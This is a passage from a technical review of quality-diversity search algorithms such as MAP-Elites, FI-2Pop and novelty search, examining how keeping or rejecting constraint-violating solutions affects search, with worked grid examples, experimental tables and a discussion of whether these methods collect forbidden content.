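The comparison is weak evidence against the violation axis itself, because εDEag also uses information about how the constraints change around a candidate and starts with a loose tolerance for violations that it gradually tightens. A fairer test would run MAP-Elites with the same mutations but replace the violation axis with either a penalty or rejection. In *MAP-Elites for Constrained Optimization*, a later version of the study, Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest adding the tightening tolerance to MAP-Elites.

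The map of violations is useful when the constraint is a budget or a weight limit, because it shows what relaxing the limit would gain. But when the constraint is a ban on producing something, mapping violations is close to the worst option, because the algorithm is designed to collect forbidden solutions at every degree of violation and breed new solutions from all of them.

### When rule-breaking solutions are stepping stones

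A mathematical argument supports keeping solutions that break a constraint. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that keeps the same number of solutions and mutates them the same way. Each new solution competes with the worst member of the whole population in the ordinary algorithm, but only within its cell in MAP-Elites. They judged both algorithms by the best single solution each found on two classic problems.

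In set cover, the task is to choose the cheapest collection of sets that together contain all m elements of some larger set. A company might want the cheapest group of suppliers that between them stock every part it needs. Qian and colleagues gave MAP-Elites one cell for each number of elements covered, from 0 to m. Only the last cell holds solutions that satisfy the constraint. The score, which the search minimises, is

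f(x) = w(x) + λ(m − c(x))

where w(x) is the cost of the collection, c(x) is the number of elements it covers, and λ is a penalty so large that any complete cover beats any incomplete one. Inside a cell, every collection covers the same number of elements and pays the same penalty. The penalty therefore cancels out, and the cheapest collection wins.

Qian and colleagues proved that MAP-Elites finds a cover of all m elements with cost at most ln m + 1 times the optimum, in an expected number of evaluations polynomial in the problem size. The search first reaches the empty collection, which has zero cost, and then moves to cells with more covered elements. When k elements are covered, the sets in the optimal solution could cover the other m − k for at most OPT, the optimal cost. At least one available set must therefore cost at most OPT/(m − k) per newly covered element. A mutation that adds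 only this set moves the search to a cell with more covered elements and raises the cost by at most that amount for each new one. Adding up these increases gives at most OPT × (1/m + … + 1/2 + 1), which is at most (ln m + 1) × OPT.

Every collection on this path except the last breaks the constraint, so the proof relies on storing infeasible solutions. The paper's counterexample for the ordinary algorithm shows what can happen without them. With 20 elements, one big set covers everything and costs 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, while 20 small sets each cover one element and cost 1. Once the population consists of copies of the big set, the only improvement is to replace it with all 20 small sets in a single mutation. The expected time to do this grows exponentially with the number of sets.

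The formal proof derives this average from a very unlikely series of events, so it does not by itself show that a typical run fails. A typical run on this example probably would fail, though, because about half of all random collections contain the big set. The penalty ranks all of these above every incomplete cover, so the incomplete covers soon disappear. The same penalty has no effect in MAP-Elites, so incomplete covers survive there as stepping stones. Rejecting them would close 20 of the 21 cells and leave MAP-Elites stuck on the big set too.

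The other problem is to choose at most k of n items to maximise a value with diminishing returns, such as the area that k sensors can monitor. Each cell now corresponds to a number of items chosen, and any selection with more than k items gets a score of −1. MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 percent, again in polynomial expected time. Qian and colleagues also give an example on which the ordinary algorithm needs exponential expected time to get much beyond half the optimum.

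Oversized selections matter only at the beginning of this proof. Random starting selections may contain too many items, and the search removes items one at a time until it reaches the empty selection. It then adds useful items one at a time, and every selection from 0 to k items is permitted. A search that starts from the empty selection can therefore reject oversized ones and keep the same guarantee. It would probably also be faster, because it would draw parents from fewer cells. In the proof, the bound on the time needed to add the items is proportional to the number of cells. With 1,000 items and a limit of 10, rejecting oversized selections reduces the number of cells from 1,001 to 11, and so reduces the bound by a factor of 91.

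## How do two-population methods work, and do they find more?

Rejecting forbidden solutions loses whatever they could have contributed to the search, and penalizing them makes them compete with permitted ones under a mixed score. A two-population method tries to avoid both problems by evolving permitted and forbidden solutions in separate populations, each with its own selection criterion. The best-known method is the feasible-infeasible two-population genetic algorithm (FI-2Pop), by Kimbrough and colleagues. Most methods based on it come from research on generating levels, maps and spaceships for video games.

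### How FI-2Pop works

1. The algorithm generates random solutions, tests each one against the constraints and sorts them into a feasible and an infeasible population.
2. In the feasible population, it selects parents only by their score.
3. In the infeasible population, it selects parents only by how little they violate the constraints. Their scores play no part.
4. Each population produces children by mutation and crossover. A feasible solution never mates with an infeasible one.
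5. The algorithm tests every child and places it in the population that matches its status, whatever its parents were. If a population has outgrown its limit, selection by that population's own criterion shrinks it again.

Suppose again that the score of a solution is x and that every x above 0.6 is forbidden. Permitted solutions are ranked by score, so 0.5 beats 0.4, while forbidden ones are ranked by how little they violate the limit, so 0.7 beats 0.9. If a parent at 0.7 has a child at 0.58, the child moves to the permitted population and outranks everything below it. The designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty. Both populations move toward 0.6 from opposite sides, and Kimbrough and colleagues observed them drawing closer together during a run.

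Exchanging children between the populations can preserve useful material that one of them loses. Kimbrough and colleagues followed a run on a standard test problem with three continuous variables and four yes-or-no variables. In the best known solution, the yes-or-no variables have the values 1, 1, 0, 1. This pattern first appeared in the feasible population in generation 20, then disappeared. In generation 26 it appeared in the infeasible population and became more common there over the rest of the run. After 5,000 generations, the best feasible solution matched the published optimum to four decimal places.

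FI-2Pop can also start without any feasible solution, because it selects infeasible solutions for being closer to feasibility from the beginning. Kimbrough and colleagues cite a problem on which it found its first feasible solution only after more than 2,500 generations. Under the death penalty, the search would have been random during those generations.

A second population of equal size doubles the number of evaluations per generation, so 5,000 generations of FI-2Pop with 50 members in each population take as many evaluations as 10,000 generations of an ordinary algorithm with 50 members. If the best solution lies far from any forbidden region, the infeasible population may do little except slow the search down. Kimbrough and colleagues also concede that good solutions near the boundary could draw FI-2Pop away from a better one well inside the feasible region, in which case the death penalty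 might do better.

Theory doesn't settle which method finds more. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that all algorithms that learn about a problem only by testing solutions perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Kimbrough and colleagues proved that this equality need not hold if the constraints stay fixed while the objective varies, and some solutions are feasible but others are not. FI-2Pop could therefore be better than random search on average, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

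### Novelty search with two populations

*Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013) adapts FI-2Pop to novelty search in two ways. Both select feasible solutions by their novelty, measured only against other feasible solutions, past and present. They differ in how they select infeasible solutions.

Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) selects infeasible solutions for closeness to feasibility, as FI-2Pop does. Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) selects both feasible and infeasible solutions for novelty, and compares infeasible solutions only with each other.

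If the permitted space consists of several separate regions, FINS should reach one of them quickly, because every infeasible solution moves towards the nearest border. But many of them may reach the same region. Under FI2NS, infeasible solutions spread out. Some will move further from any permitted space, while others may reach regions that FINS would miss. Liapis and colleagues therefore expected FINS to be faster and FI2NS to find more varied solutions.

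They also changed how many children each population has. In FI-2Pop, each population produces as many children as it has members, so with 4 feasible and 96 infeasible solutions, the feasible parents would produce only 4 of the next 100 children. The "offspring boost" raises this to 50 whenever feasible solutions are in the minority.

### The game-level experiment

In their longer 2015 study, Liapis and colleagues compared FINS and FI2NS with ordinary novelty search and with minimal criteria novelty search, which gives every infeasible solution a novelty score of zero. The task was to produce varied maps for a strategy game. Each map is a grid of tiles, and each tile is open ground, an obstacle, a player's base or a resource. A map is feasible if paths connect every base to every other base and to every resource.

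FINS needs a measure of how far a map is from feasibility. For a map with B bases and R resources, it is

f = u₁ / (B(B − 1)) + u₂ / (R × B)

Here u₁ is the number of pairs of bases with no path between them, and u₂ is the number of pairs of a base and a resource with no path between them. Suppose a wall divides a map with two bases and four resources, leaving one base and two resources on each side. Then u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 4, so f = 1/2 + 4/8 = 1. Opening a hole in the wall reduces f to 0. A repair program corrects maps with too many or too few bases or resources, so a map can fail only if paths are blocked.

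The larger maps are much harder to get right by chance:

| Maps | Tiles | Bases | Resources | Feasible maps per million random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 × 8 | 2 | 4 to 10 | 30,000 |
| Medium | 12 × 12 | 4 | 8 to 20 | 852 |
| Large | 16 × 16 | 2 to 10 | 4 to 30 | 10 |

Liapis and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each map size, with a total population of 100 maps evolving for 100 generations. FINS and FI2NS used the offspring boost. In one set of runs, most children came from recombination, which combines parts of two parent maps, with a 1 percent chance of mutation. In the other set, all children came from mutation, which changes between 5 and 20 percent of a single parent's tiles.

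Diversity here is the average share of tiles that differ between two feasible maps in the final population. At a diversity of 0.25, two large maps differ in 64 of their 256 tiles on average. The first three columns of results in the next table are for recombination. With mutation alone, every method found a feasible map in all 50 runs on every map size.

| Maps | Method | Runs that found a feasible map, of 50 | Feasible maps at the end | Diversity, recombination | Diversity, mutation only |
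|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Novelty search | 50 | 14.7 | 0.523 | 0.599 |
| Small | Minimal criteria | 50 | 96.7 | 0.402 | 0.577 |
| Small | FINS | 50 | 51.6 | 0.467 | 0.603 |
| Small | FI2NS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.523 | 0.607 |
| Medium | Novelty search | 50 | 1.2 | 0.192 | 0.392 |
| Medium | Minimal criteria | 43 | 94.7 | 0.299 | 0.567 |
| Medium | FINS | 50 | 50.1 | 0.418 | 0.577 |
| Medium | FI2NS | 50 | 47.5 | 0.481 | 0.572 |
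| Large | Novelty search | 34 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Large | Minimal criteria | 7 | 85.9 | 0.176 | 0.540 |
| Large | FINS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.361 | 0.544 |
| Large | FI2NS | 30 | 44.1 | 0.293 | 0.523 |

On large maps with recombination, FINS found a feasible map in every run, FI2NS in 30 runs and minimal criteria novelty search in 7. FINS took 8.5 generations on average, while FI2NS took 60.5 in the runs where it succeeded. Ordinary novelty search came across a feasible map in 34 runs but usually lost it, because its score gives feasible maps no advantage.

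Minimal criteria novelty search did about as well as random sampling would. A run produces roughly 10,000 maps. At 10 feasible maps per million, 10,000 random maps would include a feasible one about 10 percent of the time, or in about 5 runs out of 50. On medium maps, random sampling would succeed in almost every run, but minimal criteria novelty search failed in 7. Recombination mostly rearranges what the first 100 maps contain, which probably explains why the search did worse than random sampling.

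The diversity figures for large maps depend both on how early a method finds its first feasible map and on how well it diversifies afterwards. FI2NS had only about 40 generations left to diversify after finding one. Liapis and colleagues separated the two effects by putting one hand-made feasible map into the initial population. With recombination on large maps, diversity was then 0.431 for FI2NS, 0.360 for FINS and 0.274 for minimal criteria novelty search. So FINS had beaten FI2NS only because it found a feasible map earlier. Both methods still beat minimal criteria novelty search, which suggests that keeping infeasible maps has a benefit beyond finding the first feasible one.

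### Why mutation nearly closes the gap

With mutation alone, the three constrained methods reached almost the same diversity. On large maps, minimal criteria novelty search scored 0.540, FI2NS 0.523 and FINS 0.544. FINS still found its first feasible map sooner, in generation 6.2 on average, compared with 20.4 for minimal criteria novelty search. When the search started from the hand-made map, FINS lost that advantage too, and minimal criteria novelty search had the highest diversity, at 0.490 compared with 0.472 and 0.467 for the other two.

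A likely reason is that recombination alone adds little variety. A child of two feasible maps inherits its tiles from them, so it resembles both, and the feasible population becomes more uniform. Feasible children of infeasible parents bring in different layouts. A second population adds less when mutation is already creating new layouts. MAP-Elites often relies on mutation, and a second population might then add little variety there too.

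However, Liapis and colleagues warn against giving too much weight to the high diversity under mutation. Their measure compares maps tile by tile, and mutation changes tiles directly, so even a destructive mutation raises the measured diversity. A measure based on how the maps play might give a different result. The figures also describe only the final population, so they don't show how much of the permitted space a run explored along the way.

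The offspring boost, which gives feasible parents half of all children, contributed a good deal to the results. Without it, FI2NS with recombination ended its runs on large maps with 1.2 feasible maps instead of 44.1, and its diversity fell from 0.293 to 0.036. FINS fell from 48.9 feasible maps to 23.4, and its diversity fell from 0.361 to 0.239. Over all map sizes and both kinds of variation, the boost significantly increased the number of feasible maps in 12 of 12 comparisons and their diversity in 10. Some of the success of these methods therefore comes from the boost rather than from breeding infeasible maps.

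Liapis and colleagues also varied the starting population and the population size, from 20 to 500, for a total of 42 set-ups. FINS and FI2NS were each significantly more diverse than minimal criteria novelty search in 28 of them. Most of the exceptions had small populations. With 20 or 50 maps in total, FINS was more diverse in only 1 of 12 set-ups and FI2NS in 3, probably because half of a small population is too few maps to explore with.

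Minimal criteria novelty search ended with significantly more feasible maps than any other method in 41 of the 42 set-ups, because it fills its whole population with them once it finds one. The two-population methods ended with fewer feasible maps, but under recombination theirs were more varied. FINS was also the most reliable way to find any feasible map when such maps were extremely rare and the search had no example to start from.

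### Two populations in every cell

Khalifa and colleagues applied the idea to MAP-Elites in their bullet-hell generator Talakat. Their algorithm, Constrained MAP-Elites, stores a feasible and an infeasible population in every cell of the grid, with a shared capacity of 50 levels per cell. To create a level, the algorithm picks a cell at random and then a parent from it, favoring better-ranked levels. The child can end up in a different cell, in the other population, or both.

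When a cell exceeds its capacity of 50 levels, the algorithm removes the worst ones, starting with the infeasible levels. Once a cell has 50 feasible levels, it therefore holds no infeasible ones. A cell that no feasible level can reach keeps its infeasible levels permanently.

Talakat differs from FI-2Pop in how it scores infeasible levels. It multiplies how long an automatic player survives by the share of frames that contain bullets. This score rewards performance as well as progress towards feasibility, and it doesn't directly measure whether a level has too many spawners.

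Khalifa and colleagues ran the algorithm nine times for 24 hours each, with automatic players of different skill. The grid had three descriptors with 11 values each, or 1,331 cells. The number of levels that the player could survive grew during the runs, and levels generated with quick-reacting players demanded more input. One of the nine runs did much worse than the others for reasons they couldn't identify. They didn't test a version that only rejects infeasible levels, so the results show that the algorithm can generate suitable levels but not how much the infeasible populations helped.

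In *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites*, Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues (2020) built a similar algorithm into a tool for designing dungeon rooms. The user edits a room while the algorithm suggests alternatives, and both populations in the cells supply parents. Averaged over all seven descriptors, the rooms it generated covered 36.5 percent of the possible range, compared with 22.5 percent for an earlier version of the tool that searched only for high scores. The average score was slightly lower, at 0.89 instead of 0.92. But the earlier version already used FI-2Pop, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of the archive than for that of a second population.

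### Two separate archives

FI-MAP-Elites keeps a feasible archive and an infeasible archive, each with at most one elite per cell. *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis) describes a round as follows. The algorithm takes a parent from a random cell of one archive, mutates it and tests whether the child is feasible. A feasible child competes for a cell in the feasible archive by its score, and an infeasible child competes in the infeasible archive by how close it is to feasibility. The next round takes its parent from the other archive. While one archive is empty, all parents come from the other.

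In the 10 by 10 grid with column 5 closed, a search that starts on the left and rejects children that land in column 5 cannot reach the right side. FI-MAP-Elites would store those children in its infeasible archive and later use them as parents. A quarter of their children would land in column 6, and from there the search could fill the 50 permitted cells on the right.

Sfikas and colleagues used the algorithm to draw floor plans for games. The designer specifies the rooms, their sizes and the doors between them, and a plan has to satisfy eight constraints. An infeasible plan's feasibility score is its average over all eight constraints, with partial credit. For example, a plan with four of the five required rooms gets 0.8 for that constraint instead of 0. This lets the infeasible archive improve in small steps. They had first considered counting the constraints satisfied, as some versions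 of FI-2Pop do, but chose partial credit after preliminary tests.

Sfikas and colleagues tested 34 specifications, each on square, hexagonal and irregular grids of building blocks, with ten runs per combination and 524,288 evaluations per run. On average, the feasible archive filled 38 percent of its cells for square blocks, 37 percent for hexagonal ones and 53 percent for irregular ones. The first feasible plan appeared after an average of 430, 102 and 4,370 evaluations, respectively. For square and hexagonal blocks, about three quarters or more of the runs had a feasible plan among their first 100 random ones, so a method that rejects infeasible plans would usually have had a feasible plan to start from. They didn't run such a method for comparison.

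### Concrete shells

A concrete shell is a thin curved roof that carries its load through its shape. In *Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues (2023) worked with structural engineers to apply FI-MAP-Elites to three shell problems. Two of the problems used the same simple shell, one with all four corners fixed and the other with the corners free to slide in one direction. The third used a more complex vault with four arches.

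A design was infeasible if its maximum displacement exceeded 5 centimetres, or 6 for the complex vault. Feasible designs scored higher if they stored less elastic energy as they deformed. The descriptors measured features of the shape, such as the height of the middle and the height difference between the side arches. Both archives had 16 by 16 cells, and each run lasted 50,000 evaluations. For comparison, the engineers' usual optimiser searched for a single best design with about the same number of evaluations.

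| Shell | Feasible cells filled, FI-MAP-Elites | Feasible cells filled, optimiser | Lowest energy, FI-MAP-Elites | Lowest energy, optimiser | Infeasible cells filled, FI-MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, fixed corners | 94.3% | 0.6% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Simple, sliding corners | 88.9% | 0.7% | 0.72 | 3.01 | 99.8% |
| Complex vault | 66.9% | 0.8% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 68.3% |

FI-MAP-Elites filled far more cells than the optimiser, as expected, because the optimiser doesn't try to produce variety. The optimiser's final designs were so similar that they would occupy only one or two of the 256 cells. FI-MAP-Elites also found a better single design on two of the three problems. Sfikas and colleagues suspect that, in the case with sliding corners, the optimiser settled too early on a mediocre shape.

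They had expected the two-population approach to find feasible designs faster, but this comparison can't test that, because FI-MAP-Elites differs from the optimiser both in archiving different kinds of design and in keeping infeasible ones. Including ordinary MAP-Elites with rejection in the comparison would have separated the two effects. The last column of the table shows that, for nearly every kind of simple shell, the second archive ended up with a design that bends too much.

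### Choosing infeasible parents by their children

An infeasible solution that is close to feasibility may still lead only to poor feasible ones. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, therefore proposed choosing infeasible parents by the children they are likely to have. Their algorithm records how often each infeasible parent has feasible children and how those children score. A neural network trained on these records predicts the score of future feasible children, weighted by the probability of producing them. The algorithm selects infeasible parents by this prediction instead of by the number of constraints they break.

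They tested this on spaceships for the game Space Engineers, where a ship is infeasible if its blocks overlap or it lacks an essential part such as a cockpit. Over 20 runs of 50 generations, the best version raised the average top score of FI-2Pop from 2.89 to 2.97.

In Constrained MAP-Elites, the same change made almost no difference. The top score went from 2.584 to 2.585, and coverage fell from 6.2 to 5.8 percent. The top score rose to 2.80 only when the algorithm also favoured the highest-scoring cells instead of choosing cells at random, but coverage then dropped to 4.3 percent. Gallotta and colleagues don't report results for this way of choosing cells without the neural network, so the choice of cells alone may explain the higher score.

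### Forbidden solutions as breeding stock

The infeasible solutions in these experiments, such as a map with a blocked path, a roof that sags in a simulator or a spaceship without a cockpit, took computing time but did no harm. The researchers judged the methods by the number, quality and variety of the feasible solutions, so it made sense to accept any number of infeasible ones along the way. But if a rule prohibits producing certain content at all, a two-population method breaks it by design, because it keeps forbidden solutions and breeds more from them.

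On the 10 by 10 grid with the forbidden 4 by 4 block, suppose FI-MAP-Elites has filled all 84 permitted cells in one archive and all 16 forbidden cells in the other. Half of its parents come from the permitted cells, and 4.8 percent of their children land in the block, as under rejection. The other half come from inside the block, where 75 percent of steps lead to another forbidden cell. The crossing rate is therefore (4.8 + 75)/2, or about 40 percent. It would be 16 percent for a search with no rule, and also for Constrained MAP-Elites, which picks its cells uniformly.

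FI-2Pop behaved similarly in the run that Kimbrough and colleagues followed. In the last 100 of its 5,000 generations, the infeasible population produced about 3 feasible children per generation, and the feasible population produced about 5 infeasible ones. If each population of 50 had 50 children, about 52 of every 100 new candidates were still infeasible at the end of this successful run.

Some of these infeasible solutions can be better than every permitted one. In generation 236 of the same run, the infeasible population contained a solution with a value of 4.470, on a problem where lower is better and the permitted optimum is 4.580. It broke one constraint, reaching 4.87 against a limit of 4.64. The algorithm hadn't selected it for its value, since it doesn't use the values of infeasible solutions in selection. Kimbrough and colleagues consider such finds a benefit, because a manager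 might decide that the improvement justifies relaxing the limit. If the constraint excluded prohibited content, the search would have produced and stored a forbidden solution that outperforms every permitted one.

The methods differ in which forbidden solutions they collect. FI-2Pop and FINS favour mild violations, which could limit the harm if milder violations are also less harmful. But they need a measure of how badly a solution breaks the rule. If the test only returns yes or no, every forbidden solution ranks equally and selection among them is random. FI2NS needs no such measure, but it favours forbidden solutions that differ from one another, so it would build up a varied collection of prohibited content. The method by Gallotta and colleagues would favour forbidden solutions that produce high-scoring permitted children, however serious the violations.

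*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) presents a search for apartment layouts that people steer by repeatedly picking their favourite of four designs. All four always come from the feasible archive, so users never choose among infeasible layouts. Between choices, however, the algorithm takes every second parent from the infeasible archive.

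## Does the drive for diversity push search towards the edge?

Closing the 4 by 4 block in the 10 by 10 grid could draw a search to the block's edge even if solutions there scored no better than elsewhere. Whether it does depends on how the algorithm selects parents and whether it keeps them. Uniform selection treats edge cells like any others, a population that replaces its parents drifts away from the edge, and novelty selection moves the search towards it. Selection by past success can move the search either way. The figures for the grid and the other small examples are our own calculations, not experimental results. They assume that scores are unrelated to position unless an example gives a score.

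### Uniform selection from a full archive

Once the archive is full, closing the block lowers the crossing rate from 16 to 4.8 percent, and all remaining forbidden candidates are children of the 16 edge cells.

Each edge cell now has a 1/84 chance of supplying the parent, the same as a cell in a far corner. The 16 edge cells together supply 19 percent of parents instead of 16 percent, but only because there are fewer cells to choose from. Every other permitted cell's share grows by the same factor.

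Closing the block also changes where forbidden candidates land. The four cells at its centre receive 4 percent of all children when the block is open. When it is closed, no single step from a permitted cell reaches them, so every forbidden candidate lands in the block's outer ring of 12 cells. If solutions deeper inside the block are more harmful, closing it prevents the worst of them as well as reducing the total number of forbidden candidates.

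A finer grid doesn't change the crossing rate if mutations still move a child a tenth of the way across the map. With 100 by 100 cells, the edge is ten cells deep and contains 1,600 of the 8,400 permitted cells, which is again 19 percent. Smaller mutations do lower the rate, to about 0.5 percent if a child moves only a hundredth of the way across.

The rate can be much higher before the archive is full. If a search starts from a single solution in column 3, row 5, beside the block, it might first fill the three permitted cells around it. Three of the four filled cells would then be on the edge of the block, so almost 19 percent of the next children would land in it. The rate then falls as the search fills cells further away. A designer who seeds the search with a known permitted solution can avoid this high early rate by choosing one far from the block.

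The same dilution slows exploration in general. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, points out that the leading edge makes up a shrinking share of a growing archive, so random parents are less and less likely to produce anything new. In a full square of 10 by 10 cells, 36 percent of the cells lie on the border, compared with about 4 percent in a square of 100 by 100. Wiegand suggests favouring parents on the leading edge. This could be risky under a prohibition, because the edge of a forbidden region permanently remains a leading edge, while other edges stop being one once the search has filled the cells beyond them.

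Go-Explore, an algorithm that Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues survey, favours newly discovered solutions by counting how often the search has visited and selected each one. Visit counts alone would give edge cells a small advantage, because under uniform selection an edge cell in the example receives children from three neighbours instead of four, and so gets only three quarters as many visits as other cells. Selection counts counteract this, because they rise each time the algorithm picks an edge cell, whether or not the child survives.

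### Populations that replace their parents

MAP-Elites keeps an elite no matter how many of its children fail. Many other evolutionary algorithms replace each generation with its children, so a parent's lineage ends if all its children are forbidden.

A row of five permitted cells with a forbidden cell at each end shows the effect. Half of all children stay in their parent's cell, a quarter land one cell to the left and a quarter one cell to the right. The algorithm discards forbidden children, and the survivors multiply until the population is back to its full size. If each cell starts with 100 members, each end cell has 75 before the survivors multiply, because it keeps 50 of its own children and receives 25 from its only permitted neighbour. The three inner cells still have 100 each. The cells next to the ends receive fewer children in the next generation, so the losses gradually spread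 inwards.

The population eventually settles into fixed shares. Two other rules give different results on the same row:

| What happens when a child is forbidden | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent stays where it is | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It never happens, because every move goes to a permitted neighbour | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
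| The child dies and the parent is not kept | 13% | 23% | 27% | 23% | 13% |

The calculation comes from evolutionary biology, where van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, studied populations in which many genetic sequences work equally well and their neighbours work badly or not at all. The working sequences form a network, with a link between any two that differ by a single mutation. If Pₛ is the share of the population at sequence s, the shares stop changing when

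⟨d⟩ × Pₛ = the sum of the shares of all the working neighbours of s

Here ⟨d⟩ is the population's average number of working neighbours. The shares form the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which sequences are linked. In the row of five cells, ⟨d⟩ is 1.73. Multiplying the first cell's share, 13.4 percent, by 1.73 gives 23.2 percent, the share of its only permitted neighbour.

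If the population were spread evenly over the row, 10 percent of children would be forbidden. With the settled shares, 6.7 percent are. Lineages that stay away from the edge lose fewer children and so grow faster, even though no individual deliberately avoids it. Biologists call the result mutational robustness, because the surviving population is less sensitive to mutation than a random sample of working sequences. In the 10 by 10 grid, such a population would be sparse around the closed block and densest in the four outer corners.

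The first two rules in the table correspond to two random walks that van Nimwegen and colleagues use for comparison. A "blind ant" picks any neighbouring position and stays where it is if that position is forbidden, so in the long run it spends equal time at every permitted position. A "myopic ant" picks only among permitted neighbours and spends time at each position in proportion to how many permitted neighbours that position has. Positions at the edge have fewer, so an algorithm that generates only permitted children can avoid the edge too, even though it never loses a child there.

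They tested the theory on simulated RNA, a molecule that folds into different shapes depending on its sequence. They chose one target shape for sequences of 18 letters and listed a network of 51,028 sequences that fold into it. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, of which 12.0 on average preserve the shape. The theory predicted that an evolving population would move towards sequences with more shape-preserving mutations, about 15.7 on average, and large simulated populations did so wherever they started. This moves the population away from the edge of the network, but about 71 percent of mutations still destroy the shape, compared with 78 percent for a random member of the network.

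The effect also depends on population size. In a very small population, all members usually share the same sequence. A failed mutant disappears and the rest remain, so the population moves like the blind ant. In the RNA simulations, the full effect appeared only when population size times mutation rate reached about 500. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the same theory to protein evolution and distinguishes the same two cases. According to *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008), recombination also concentrates a population in the parts of a network where most neighbours work, if the population is varied enough.

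Repulsion also requires children to resemble their parents. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) shows that repulsion doesn't occur under "house of cards" mutation, in which a child's quality is unrelated to its parent's. If a mutation can land anywhere, every parent is equally likely to have a forbidden child, whatever the parent's position.

Something similar may have happened in Chromaria, the simulated world where creatures had to plant themselves on a matching colour to reproduce. The rate of successful planting roughly doubled over the runs, which could partly reflect selection for lineages whose mutants still succeed. The creatures could also have become better at finding a suitable spot.

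### Novelty selection

Selecting for novelty tends to draw a search back to the edge, because solutions there have neighbours on one side only. If solutions sit at each whole number from 0 to 10, everything beyond 10 is forbidden, and novelty is the mean distance to the k = 4 nearest neighbours, the solution at 5 has neighbours at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2 and scores 1.5. The solution at 10 has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 and scores 2.5.

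Before the search has explored beyond 10, the solution at 10 scores 2.5 whether or not the region is forbidden. If the region is allowed, some of that solution's children land at 11 and 12, and its score falls to 1.5 once they are in the archive. If the region is forbidden, the algorithm discards those children and the score stays at 2.5.

| Situation | Score at 5 | Score at 8 | Score at 9 | Score at 10 |
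|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with solutions beyond 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Closed beyond 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Closed, with a second solution at 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

This effect doesn't require a prohibition. The solution at 0 scores 2.5 whether a rule, the laws of physics or the end of a scale prevents solutions below 0. Novelty selection therefore favours every outer limit of the space, and a forbidden region adds another.

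Crowding limits the attraction of the edge. A second solution at 10 removes the whole advantage, as the last row of the table shows. The search also crowds the edge as it runs, because half of the children of a parent at 10 land at 9 if every mutation moves one step. One surviving child at 9 lowers the score at 10 from 2.5 to 1.75, and a second lowers it to 1.25, which is below the score in the middle. Selection then favours other parts of the space until they become more crowded than the edge.

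Whether the edge stays crowded depends on which solutions count as neighbours. A second solution at 9 has a novelty score of only 1, so with an entry threshold of 2 it would never join the permanent archive. It would lower the score at 10 only until it left the current population, and then the search could return to the edge. The threshold keeps the archive evenly spaced but preserves the edge's advantage. Cully and Demiris note that novelty search depends on solutions accumulating in explored regions, because this keeps the scores changing. Their own archive limits this accumulation by requiring a minimum distance between solutions. They suggest guiding the search with a second archive in which solutions can accumulate, and returning only the evenly spaced one to the user.

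In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found that, in a bounded space, novelty search kept returning to areas it had already explored, whereas a search rewarded for distance beyond the explored area went to the border and stayed there. The second search's reward ignores crowding, so a solution at the border keeps its high score however many others are there.

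The attraction to the edge weakens as the number of descriptors grows. At a straight boundary, half of the space around a solution is empty, so its k nearest neighbours extend further into the permitted side. If solutions are evenly spread and k is large, the distances to these neighbours are about 2^(1/d) times those in the interior, where d is the number of descriptors. This factor is 2 for one descriptor, 1.41 for two and 1.12 for six. It also depends on the shape of the boundary. In a right-angled outer corner of a two-dimensional map, three quarters of the surrounding space is missing and the factor is 2. At the edge of a small hole, less than half is missing and the factor is below 1.41.

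### Novelty on a grid

A grid allows a simpler measure of novelty. Cully and Demiris count the filled cells within a fixed distance of a solution, and a lower count means greater novelty. If the distance is one cell, a solution in the middle of a full area has eight filled neighbours, including diagonal ones. We can then choose parents in proportion to the number of neighbours missing from those eight. With the block closed and all 84 permitted cells full, the parents come from these cells:

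| Cells | Number of cells | Missing neighbours per cell | Share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer corners of the grid | 4 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Rest of the outer border | 32 | 3 | 60% |
| Edge of the block | 16 | 2 or 3 | 25% |
| Cells touching the block only at a corner | 4 | 1 | 2.5% |
| All others | 28 | 0 | 0% |

Edge cells supply 25 percent of parents, compared with 19 percent under uniform selection, and the crossing rate rises from 4.8 to 6.25 percent. The effect is stronger at the outer border, where 43 percent of the permitted cells supply 72.5 percent of parents.

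If the block is open, only cells on the outer border have missing neighbours once all 100 cells are full, so every parent comes from there and no child lands in the block. Closing the block therefore raises the long-run crossing rate from 0 to 6.25 percent. Opening it wouldn't keep the search out, however, because the search must first visit all 16 forbidden cells to fill them.

The calculation treats closed cells as empty. If the algorithm counted them as filled, cells at the edge of the block would have no empty neighbours, and the algorithm would no longer favour them.

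This way of counting also gives all solutions in the interior of a full grid the same, lowest possible novelty. Cully and Demiris observed that a search using it concentrated on the borders and left the centre poorly filled. Under the ordinary distance-based score, some interior solutions are always more novel than others, because solutions in an archive without cells are not perfectly evenly spaced.

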